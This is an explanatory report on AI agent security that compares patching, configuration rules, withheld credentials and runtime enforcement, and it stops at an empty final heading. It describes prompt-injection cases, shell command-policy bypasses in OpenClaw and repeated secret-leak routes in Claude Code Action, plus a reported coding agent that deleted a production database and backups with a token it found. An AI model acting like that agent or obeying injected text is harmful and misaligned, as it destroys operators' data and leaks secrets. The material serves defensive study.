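# Runtime governance and patching for AI agents: what each layer of defence can and cannot prevent

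## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and where do the four defences act?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it carry out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A language model alone produces only text, which changes nothing until a person acts on it. An agent acts directly, with whatever access its operator has given it, so a flaw in its software or a manipulated model can delete a database or publish a password within seconds. Operators have four main defences, which act at different points between the model's output and its effect. They can patch the software, write rules into its settings, withhold access to anything sensitive, or place a component outside the agent's control that checks each action as the agent attempts it.

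### From the model's output to its effect

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings, plan over several steps, use outside tools, and update their memory with the results. The model does the planning, and most of the rest is done by the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions and holds the approval rules and settings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

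*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, handles a request. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. It sends this to the model and reads the reply. The reply may be a final message to the user, or contain a tool call, a request to use a particular function or service. Here the model might request a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

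When the model emits a tool call, nothing has happened yet outside the conversation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". Joshi, who built a harness called Crewroom, distinguishes two controls between the request and its effect. A permission layer, made of rules and approval prompts, determines whether the call may run. A sandbox, an isolated environment, limits which files, processes and network addresses the call can reach once it runs. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, along with web pages, project files, extensions and text from other agents.

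Two tool calls from the same model can go through different checks before they take effect. In Codex CLI, the sandbox covers the shell tool that OpenAI supplies. Users can also connect tools from outside servers, but Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox those, so each server has to enforce its own limits.

### A running example

A coding agent might help maintain an open-source project. It reads bug reports, which anyone can file. It can also read the repository's secrets, which are the passwords and access keys the project uses to publish releases. It has internet access so that it can download software packages and post replies.

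An agent may have ordinary reasons to access sensitive data, communicate with outside systems or read untrusted content, but combining all three is dangerous. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send the sensitive data out. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn against giving one agent all three abilities.

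Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, tested agents that three AI vendors ran on their own repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Meged describes a pattern in which a bot reads a tidy bug report before any person does, gets approval for commands it found in the report, and posts their output publicly.

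### Five kinds of failure

**A code defect** is a mistake in the harness or in another program that the agent uses. A defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) quotes a definition of a vulnerability: a weakness in software or hardware code that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that somebody can read, alter or disable something that they should not be able to. In the running example, the maintainer has forbidden network commands whenever the agent works on public bug reports, but a defect makes the harness skip that restriction in unattended runs. A forbidden command then runs and sends a secret out.

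Meged found a defect of this general type in Google's Gemini CLI, which did not enforce a configured restriction at execution time. Google's advisory, a published notice of a software flaw, gave it a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under version 3 of the system, the NVD labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. Many advisories also carry a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

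Defects in harnesses are probably common, though the evidence from any one product is thin. Joshi, who built Crewroom, checked it against a 30-item list of good behaviour and found that 11 items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. The list covers display and billing as well as security, but the failed items included hiding login details from every tool and approving a shell command only after reading it exactly.

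In **prompt injection**, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys. This happens because a model receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's, whereas a database can keep commands separate from data. In the running example, an attacker files a bug report that tells the agent to include the project's secrets in its reply. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to imagine that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

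Some vulnerabilities in the official records involve both prompt injection and a code defect. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for hosting code, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. The entry lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw, as it would for any other bug. GitLab could fix how its product handled the model without making the model immune to hidden instructions. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft guide on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers. The working group behind the guide held that most such flaws arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

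**Unsafe settings** can cause harm even when the software has no defect, because it does what its configuration permits. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured. Once a user approves a prompt, or the agent runs a shell command, the agent can reach authentication keys and protected data on the same computer. Settings can also remove the approval step. Anthropic's documentation describes a mode that skips permission prompts and advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. The maintainer in the running example, tired of approving the same commands every morning, might turn on such a mode on a machine that holds the real release keys. The agent could then carry out a mistaken or malicious command without asking for approval.

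**Error or overreach by the agent** can also happen without an attacker. Overreach is an action that the agent was technically permitted to take but its user did not want. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, written by an executive at a security company, describes a case at PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent working on a staging task, which should have affected only a test copy of the system, deleted the production database and several backups in nine seconds. Its instructions explicitly prohibited destructive actions, but during the task it had found an access token that gave it far more authority than it needed. In the running example, a user reports a failed release, and the agent might try to help by posting the full log, including secrets, on the public thread.

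**A malicious component** is a plug-in, tool server or other add-on that its author built to do harm or that someone later tampered with. Mavračić's *Governing AI that actually listens* mentions malicious "skills" in the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that went viral in early 2026. A skill extends what an agent can do. The maintainer might install a plug-in that sorts bug reports but also copies any key it finds to its author's server. Such a plug-in may run ordinary program code without any request from the model, in which case the harness has no tool call to examine.

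One incident can involve several of these failures. Meged regards prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism in the attacks on the three vendors, and attributes the vulnerabilities to how each harness granted trust. Each harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Research has covered these kinds of failure unevenly. Of the 85 papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% concerned what reaches the model, mainly prompt injection and related manipulation, while 4.7% concerned the agent's actions, including tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

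### The four defences and their boundaries

All five failures can end with a stranger receiving a repository secret. Each defence would act on that transfer at a different place.

| Defence | What the operator does | What refuses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Installs corrected code | Nothing new; the corrected code lacks the known flaw | Before the attempt |
| Configuration policy | Writes a rule against upload commands | The harness | When the model requests the command |
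| Permission restriction | Gives the agent no credential for the secret | The store that holds the secret | When the agent asks for the secret |
| Runtime enforcement | Puts a check on outgoing connections | The check | When the command tries to connect |

A patch is a software change that removes a known flaw. It may apply to the harness, a plug-in or the underlying operating system. The flaw remains exploitable on a machine until the operator installs the patch, a period security specialists call the exposure window.

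Configuration policy is the set of written settings and rules for what the harness should allow, refuse or ask about. Claude Code, for instance, has "deny", "ask" and "allow" rules. Anthropic specifies that the harness checks them in that order, so a broad refusal overrides a narrower permission. Organisations can also distribute managed settings that take precedence over a user's own.

Many developers rely on a system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the conversation, to tell an agent what it must not disclose. A prohibition in the prompt works differently from the same prohibition in a setting. According to Anthropic, prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the same point in terms of probability. An instruction makes a forbidden action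 less likely, but it cannot stop the action if the model proposes it anyway. A system prompt therefore does not count as configuration policy or as any of the other three defences.

Permission restriction means withholding credentials, data or tools, so that the resource itself blocks the agent. It follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task needs. Rittenhouse and Johnson apply this principle to company records. If an employee cannot open a record through the normal application, an agent working for that employee should not be able to retrieve it either. The system that holds the records should enforce this limit before any data reaches the model.

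Configuration policy and permission restriction are easy to confuse because Anthropic and other vendors use "permissions" for the rules inside the harness. The two defences differ in where the refusal comes from. Claude Code can hide a tool from the model if a deny rule names it, but the service behind the tool would still accept a request that arrived by another route with a valid credential. Hiding the tool is therefore configuration policy, even though it looks like withholding access. If the operator revokes the credential, the service refuses requests by every route, which is permission restriction.

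Runtime enforcement is a component outside the model's control that allows or blocks actions as the agent attempts them. It sits at an enforcement point, a place in the system that actions must pass through to be checked. One form is a proxy that examines outgoing network requests. Another is a policy engine, a separate program that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Some policy engines also consider earlier steps. For example, one could allow the coding agent to post replies but block them once the agent has read a secret.

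A sandbox is also a form of runtime enforcement, with a fixed rule. The operator decides in advance which folders and network addresses programs can reach, and the operating system enforces that decision on every attempt. Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands uses the isolation features of macOS and Linux, and any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. The limits therefore also apply to any script the agent writes and runs, whatever the script contains.

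Some products combine features of more than one defence. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness whose built-in function maps each proposed tool call to "allow", "prompt" or "deny", and presents this as governance. The function runs at the moment of action, but it fits better under configuration policy because it is part of the harness and follows the harness's own rules. A defect in the harness could therefore disable both the rule and the refusal. Claude Code also supports hooks, which are separate programs that the harness calls before a tool runs and that can block it. A hook is a runtime check, although it is enforced inside the harness. Anthropic also merges some file and domain rules from the settings into the sandbox's configuration, so the harness and the operating system both act on a rule that the operator writes once.

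The table has no row for human approval because something else has to trigger it. Either a setting or a policy engine can require the harness to ask the maintainer before each upload. Kaptein and colleagues also argue that human approval depends on another mechanism to trigger it, and they add that a reviewer facing a long context under time pressure may approve by reflex.

### What "runtime governance" refers to

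Much of the writing on runtime enforcement uses the broader term "runtime governance", but authors, many of whom have products to sell, disagree about what it includes. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom list an affiliation with the company Kyvvu, reserve it for a policy engine that operates outside the agent. Mavračić, who directs the company Symbiotic Dynamics, uses it for rules that the agent carries and evaluates itself, because outside platforms supposedly cannot act at the moment of decision. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that control physical machines, includes policy checks, monitoring, interruption, recovery, human approval and logging in its runtime governance layer. In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an executive of the security vendor Exabeam likewise counts both enforced permissions and behaviour monitoring as part of mature governance.

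These definitions group components that can stop an action with components that only record it. Kaptein and colleagues separate the two by timing. A check that evaluates a proposed action before it runs can prevent a violation, while a system that receives the logs afterwards can detect one and raise an alarm. Detection may be the only option when an organisation rents an agent from an outside service that exposes logs but offers no way to intercept actions. Data Protection Report's *How to approach governance of AI agents* (2026) calls after-the-fact detection useful but "the wrong layer to lean on", and compares it to trying to make aviation safe mainly by investigating crashes. A log prevents nothing by itself. In the running example, the maintainer could identify the leaked key from the log but would still have to revoke it before somebody used it.

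## What does a patch fix, and how long does it take to arrive?

A patch stops an attack only once the operator has installed it. Before that, somebody has to find the flaw, report it and write the fix, and a delay at any of these steps leaves the system exposed for longer.

### From private report to installed fix

People who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately, because a public report would inform attackers before anyone had a fix. The developer confirms the problem, changes the code and releases a new version, often with an advisory. Operators then install the new version. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a case involving Claude Code in which a malicious project could run commands on a user's computer and steal the user's Anthropic access key once the user downloaded and opened the project. The researchers, who work at the security firm Check Point,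 reported this to Anthropic, worked with its security team and published their account in February 2026.

A small patch can eliminate a vulnerability. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes one such patch to OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Nextcloud Talk. Operators can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent account identifier or their display name matched the list, and because users can change their display names at will, a stranger could pass as someone on it. The developers regarded matching by display name as a feature, and the project's own tests confirmed that it worked. The patch removed the display name check, which stopped this kind of impersonation for everyone who installed it.

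Of the four defences, only a patch corrects the flawed code. A configuration rule, a missing credential or a runtime check can block some uses of the flaw or limit the damage, but the code stays in place and an attacker may reach it by another route. Once a correct patch is installed, the operator no longer has to anticipate how someone might exploit that flaw.

How the patch reaches an installation depends on who runs the software. With a hosted agent, the vendor runs the harness on its own servers and can replace it for all customers at once. A self-updating agent runs on the user's machine but downloads new versions automatically, so the user may only have to restart it. With a self-managed agent, the operator chooses the version, and the flaw remains until someone installs a patched one. Operators of build pipelines often pin the agent to one version so that a vendor's change does not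 suddenly break their work.

Installing every update immediately can also bring in malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* describes a malicious October 2026 release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. Version 1.107.0 collected cloud credentials, access keys and the configuration of AI coding tools every time Python started. An installation that updated itself would have fetched this version without anyone choosing it. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice such a release, but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

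### What 470 OpenClaw advisories contained

Suwansathit and her colleagues at Texas A&M University studied all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, while developers were still merging fixes for the audit, and 247 more came in March and April. The researchers assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system and mapped those parts to the stages of an attack. For selected flaws they also compared the code before and after the patch to find the underlying mistake.

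| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Receives messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Determines which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Isolates tools in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
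| Plug-ins and skills | Installs and loads extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | Connects OpenClaw to its surroundings | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the chat connections account for just over half of the advisories. Many of the flaws there are familiar from other networked software, such as a failure to check who sent a message, and developers know how to fix them. The 2.3% for the context window does not measure how common prompt injection is, because people file advisories when they see code that a developer could correct. An injection that works because the model follows instructions it shouldn't may never produce one. The total also reflects how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January, when it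 did not yet have a mature process for handling reports.

The 77 advisories about command policy show how one mistaken assumption can produce many separate flaws. OpenClaw let operators approve certain shell commands in advance, and it checked each new command by reading its text. This works only if the text reveals what the command will do. In practice the shell rewrites the text before running it, and programs interpret their own options. Suwansathit and colleagues examined three bypasses that the project patched between 22 and 24 February:

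- The shell can join text that is split across lines, so the command it ran could differ from the one OpenClaw had read.
- Some programs bundle many tools under one name. When a user approved the bundle for one purpose, OpenClaw remembered the approval for the others too.
- Many tools accept shortened names for their options. OpenClaw refused a dangerous option by its full name and let the abbreviation through.

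People reported these as unrelated bugs, and developers fixed each one separately. Each fix closed the reported bug, but an attacker could bypass the check again by finding another way to make a command's text differ from its behaviour. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a checker that works out how the shell will interpret a command and refuses any command it cannot interpret, and they consider a longer list of forbidden text the wrong remedy.

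A similar repetition occurred in the chat connections. In an earlier February snapshot of 190 advisories, 13 involved the mistake of trusting a name that its owner can change. The connections to Telegram, Discord, iMessage and other services each had separate code and needed a separate patch. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13.

Advisories cover only what somebody has reported as a flaw in the product. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, looked at complaints from users as well. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern about OpenClaw. They matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. The 342 reports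 yielded 521 matches across 59 types of mistake. Failures of access control made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, injection of untrusted content 16.7%, and unsafe execution of things like plug-ins 11.7%.

Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anybody could exploit these weaknesses, so a match means only that a report contained evidence of one. Their categories also mix defects with operators' choices. Access failures, for example, include weak authentication in the software, gateways that owners left open to the internet, and agents that sent messages nobody had asked for. A patch helps with weak authentication and perhaps with a default that made open gateways likely. The Reddit and GitHub material is therefore a useful correction to the advisory counts, where nearly everything looks fixable because people file advisories about things that can be fixed.

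### Repeated fixes in Anthropic's pipeline

The same pattern of good fixes and new bypasses appeared in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in automated GitHub workflows. Meged, the Novee engineer who tested three vendors' agents, reported a series of flaws in it. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic patched each one, and that each patch showed him what behaviour the company now considered safe and so where to look next. In the final round he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. It needed no connection to an attacker's server and left no trace in the logs. Anthropic paid bounties across the rounds and, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

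Meged says that each patch closed the specific hole and that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. He criticises the design, which lets an early judgement that a command is safe carry over to the stage that publishes the command's output. He thinks that paying for each bypass separately encouraged the company to consider the matter closed while the exposure remained.

Other researchers' findings support him. Microsoft (2026) found that the same component could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes further routes to those secrets that a researcher known as RyotaK found. One bypassed guards that Anthropic had built to block the kind of file access it used. It is hard to explain three parties finding ways to the same secrets as the result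 of unrelated mistakes, even though a popular product that pays bounties will attract many reports whatever its design.

Each patch still had some value, because it stopped a working attack and forced anyone who wanted to steal secrets to find a new one. How much protection this gave depends on whether the later leaks were harder for attackers to find than the earlier ones. Meged says that the attacks became harder for defenders to detect, which is a different matter and a problem for those who rely on monitoring.

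A vendor can also ship a design change as a patch. Google changed how Gemini CLI grants trust in unattended runs, which broke compatibility with existing set-ups, and called its advisory an update to the trust model. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow so that instructions planted in one stage could less easily carry over to the next. Meged's preferred fix is for the harness to check again when it uses a result. Changes like these address a whole group of attacks, but they may require operators to rewrite their workflows, which gives vendors a reason to try a narrow fix first. A fully patched pipeline was protected against the leaks Meged had already reported but was still vulnerable to new ones.

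### How well models repair such flaws

Language models have made it easier to find flaws, and developers now use them to write fixes too. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes linked to GitHub's reviewed security advisories and found 448 advisories with a change that explicitly credited a coding agent. A credit shows that an agent took part in the change, but not that it wrote the security fix alone or that the fix was good.

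*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of automated fixes. Its dataset, LiLCVE, holds 116 flaws in software that uses language models. For 41 of them, an attack has to pass through the model, for instance by getting it to write a harmful database query that the program then runs. The other 75 are conventional bugs in the same kind of software. The researchers tested 20 combinations of five repair programs and four models on these flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if the software still built, every test attack failed and normal functions kept working.

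On average, the 20 set-ups repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involve the model and 36.6% of the conventional ones, but results varied widely with the model doing the repair. With the repair program OpenHands, GPT-4o fixed 3 of the 41 flaws that involve the model, while GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22 (54%). GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well on the conventional flaws, fixing 42 of 75 (56%). Stronger models have come out since, so current rates are probably higher.

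Ma and colleagues estimated that the odds of repairing a flaw that involves the model were 0.58 times the odds for a conventional flaw. The ratio rose to 0.78 when they adjusted for all the other differences they considered at once, including programming language and severity, so those differences may explain some of the gap. The developers' own patches were also larger for flaws that involve the model, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for conventional flaws.

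Most failed repairs either stopped the attack or kept the software working, but not both. Depending on the repair program, 27% to 44% of the failed attempts kept the software working but left the attack open, and 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke something users need. In one case, a model had to stop LlamaIndex, a tool for connecting language models to data, from running harmful database queries. The repair rejected any query containing certain words, which also blocked harmless queries. The human developers instead made the database refuse the harmful action, however the query was worded. The failed repair relied on checking the text of a command, as OpenClaw's command policy did.

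The flaws most relevant to agents are those in how a model selects tools or fills in their details. The dataset has only seven, too few for a firm repair rate, and no set-up repaired more than two of them. Cost was not a major obstacle, since a successful repair of a flaw involving the model cost between $0.07 and $10.11. A developer still has to establish that the patch stops every variant of the attack without breaking anything, and the tested set-ups fell short on this.

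### How many known flaws stay open

The OpenClaw figures allow a rough estimate of how far an installation falls behind. The 470 advisories came in over 75 days, or about 6.3 a day. Suppose that each fix ships with its advisory and that the operator updates once a week. Right after an update no published flaw is open. A week later about 44 are, so the average over the week is about 22. The general rule is:

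average number of open flaws = advisories per day × average number of days each stays open

With weekly updates, a flaw stays open for 3.5 days on average, so at the overall rate of 6.3 advisories a day, an operator would have about 22 open flaws on average. Daily updates would lower that number to about 3, and updates every 30 days would raise it to about 94. The number also rises in proportion to the reporting rate. Between 17 and 28 February, when 150 advisories appeared in 12 days, an operator who updated weekly would have had about 44 open flaws on average. If fixes come out after their advisories, each day of delay adds another 6.3 open flaws at the overall rate.

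Few operators would have been exposed to all 22. OpenClaw connects to 15 chat services, and a flaw in the Discord connection does not affect someone who uses only Telegram. The pace may have slowed later in the year. Segal and colleagues counted 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's reviewed database by 23 September. If the two counts are comparable, roughly one a day was added after mid-April. GitHub reviews advisories before including them, so the true number could be higher.

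Operators also have to learn that a fix exists. GitHub's Dependabot, which warns projects about vulnerable software they depend on, works from reviewed advisories. Segal and colleagues found that advisories were reviewed about 20 days after first publication on average, down from 35 days for those published between July 2022 and August 2025. Operators who rely only on these warnings may therefore start patching late, even if they install updates quickly.

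The numbers of advisories and CVE entries have both grown. By 23 September, the database held 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 for each of the previous three years. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by mid-November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

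Somebody has to assess each reported flaw and write any fix it needs, and many open-source projects have few people to do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, had produced more than 23,000 findings by the middle of 2026 but only 126 published CVE entries. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442. Some findings will be duplicates or too minor for a CVE number, so the difference is not a count of unrepaired flaws.

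### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that has stayed stable, and VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones during the year. The percentage should be read with care, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in attacks. Partly for this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. In VulnCheck's separate count of flaws found with AI, a similar share was exploited (14 of 1,061).

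There is less time to patch the flaws that attackers do use. VulnCheck measured a median of 120 days between publication and known exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026. After VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller that supermarkets use, its decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit them within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so owners had no update to install.

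Whatever the median, patching comes too late for a large group of flaws. In the first half of 2026, 23.4% of the exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* gives 23.6% for 2024 and 29.0% for 2025, with no clear trend across the three periods. Some of these flaws had a public advisory before they had a CVE entry, so a few operators could have patched in time. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, so someone who updates once a month could be late for many of them.

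All of these figures cover software in general. VulnCheck lists AI agents among the products that attackers have begun to exploit, but the 80-day wait before an attack and the 1.4% chance of exploitation may not apply to a flaw in a harness.

Clubic reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA abandoned fixed patch deadlines in June 2026. The agency now advises organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already exploiting and those on machines reachable from the internet, instead of going by severity score alone. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise recommends setting priorities by exploitation, exposure and harm to the business. By these criteria, a coding agent that reads public bug reports and holds release keys should be among the first systems patched, even when an advisory rates its flaw as moderate.

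### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 two critical flaws in the programming language PHP strained the whole patching cycle. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and the flaws let an attacker take over a server without a password. Their timing is unusually well documented, though they have no special connection to AI agents. The timeline draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, on Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which uses the PHP Foundation's own review, and on Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

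| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers at Calif and Wiz find the flaws with the help of AI |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers leak, without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its working attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
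| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard releases software that already contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases its patches |
| 24 October | Decoy servers record the first confirmed break-in |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

The longest delay came before any of this. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The faulty code dates back to at least 2012. By 2026, three teams had independently found the same flaws within about five weeks, according to a Cloud Security Alliance estimate cited by Lupa.cz. When several researchers with AI tools can find a flaw at nearly the same time, an attacker may find it too, so a private report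 gives the developer less time to fix it than it used to.

Traffic figures exaggerated the early attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive spoke of millions of exploitation attempts soon after the release, but when the hosting company Webglobe examined thousands of suspicious requests to its own servers, most were scans checking for vulnerable servers. Fastly found that the senders of about a third of the traffic from tools named after the flaws described it as defensive. PHP's security team found no working attack among those circulating straight after the release. Most operators who patched within two days therefore probably did so before an effective attack reached them, although nobody knows whether the person behind the attempt on 17 October had one.

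The speed of installation depended heavily on who was responsible for it. According to OVHcloud's *php2shell*, the hosting company patched all 15 versions of PHP it offers on about 5,000 servers. These servers host more than six million websites, whose owners had to do nothing. The PHP project had no fix for eight of those versions, so the company's engineers wrote one. Lupa.cz reports that Webglobe updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours and finished the oldest versions the following day. The updates caused brief outages because services had to restart.

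People who ran their own servers had to do this work themselves. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. After the release, a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* said that most PHP servers were still unpatched. *php2shell PHP Flaw*, a hosting provider's notice to customers, points out that updating WordPress or its plug-ins does not help, because the flaws are in PHP underneath. Similarly, an agent harness that updates itself does not update the operating system, language and libraries it runs on unless somebody has set it up to do so.

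Installing the patch does not undo a theft. Wiz showed that one variant of the PHP attack could read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without running any code, so it leaves little evidence. Infosecurity Magazine describes an intruder who used the flaws to enter a US government-affiliated network through its firewall and then targeted its users' passwords. An operator whose agent was exposed before the patch would have to replace every credential the agent could reach and end its open sessions. This is slow and often breaks other systems that depend on the old credentials.

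### Which failures a patch can end

Only a patch can completely fix a code defect. In the running example, a corrected harness would apply the maintainer's ban on network commands to unattended runs too, which would stop the leak through that defect. A patch protects only against defects that somebody has found and fixed, and only from the day it is installed.

A patch only partly protects against prompt injection. It can block one way for a manipulated model to cause damage, as GitLab's fix did, but changing the model's own behaviour would require retraining.

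Patches do little about unsafe settings already in place. A vendor can ship safer defaults, but updates usually don't change settings an operator has chosen. One of RyotaK's routes into Claude Code Action relied on a setting in Anthropic's example workflow that let anyone trigger the agent. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky, but many projects had copied the example, and correcting it does not change their copies.

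When an agent makes a mistake or overreaches but the software works correctly, the developer has nothing to patch. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had a valid token that allowed the deletion. The vendor could add a confirmation step before deletions, but that would add a rule for the harness to apply rather than fix a flaw.

When a component is malicious, a patch can fix the installer or remove a plug-in identified as harmful, but it cannot change the author's intent. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an OpenClaw skill that claimed to provide stock prices and told users to first install a required program, which was malware. OpenClaw loaded the skill's text as designed, the agent passed the instruction on, and a user who followed it ran the program outside all of OpenClaw's checks.

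## Can a model be patched against hidden instructions?

Developers can retrain a model to resist hidden instructions, and some recent models resist them far better than their predecessors. But nobody has yet found a change that rules out prompt injection the way correcting a line of code eliminates a known bug.

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, an old attack on websites, has a complete fix. A site might insert a visitor's name into a command written in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, a badly built site passes it on as part of the command, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank where the name will go. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types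 as a value. The developer therefore does not have to guess what an attacker might type.

A language model has no parser that separates instructions from data, because both reach it as one stretch of text. A label such as "the following text is untrusted" is part of the same text.

Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an agent also has good reasons to let a stranger's text influence what it does. The maintainer in the running example wants the agent to read the steps in a bug report and try them. Even a model that recognised every instruction in the report could not ignore them all and would have to judge which ones served the maintainer's purpose.

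David C of the National Cyber Security Centre concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to use databases. Better defaults came only after years of breaches.

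OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble such manipulation rather than a blunt order to override earlier instructions. The comparison suggests a more forgiving standard, since organisations routinely employ people who could be deceived. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

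### What developers do instead of a patch

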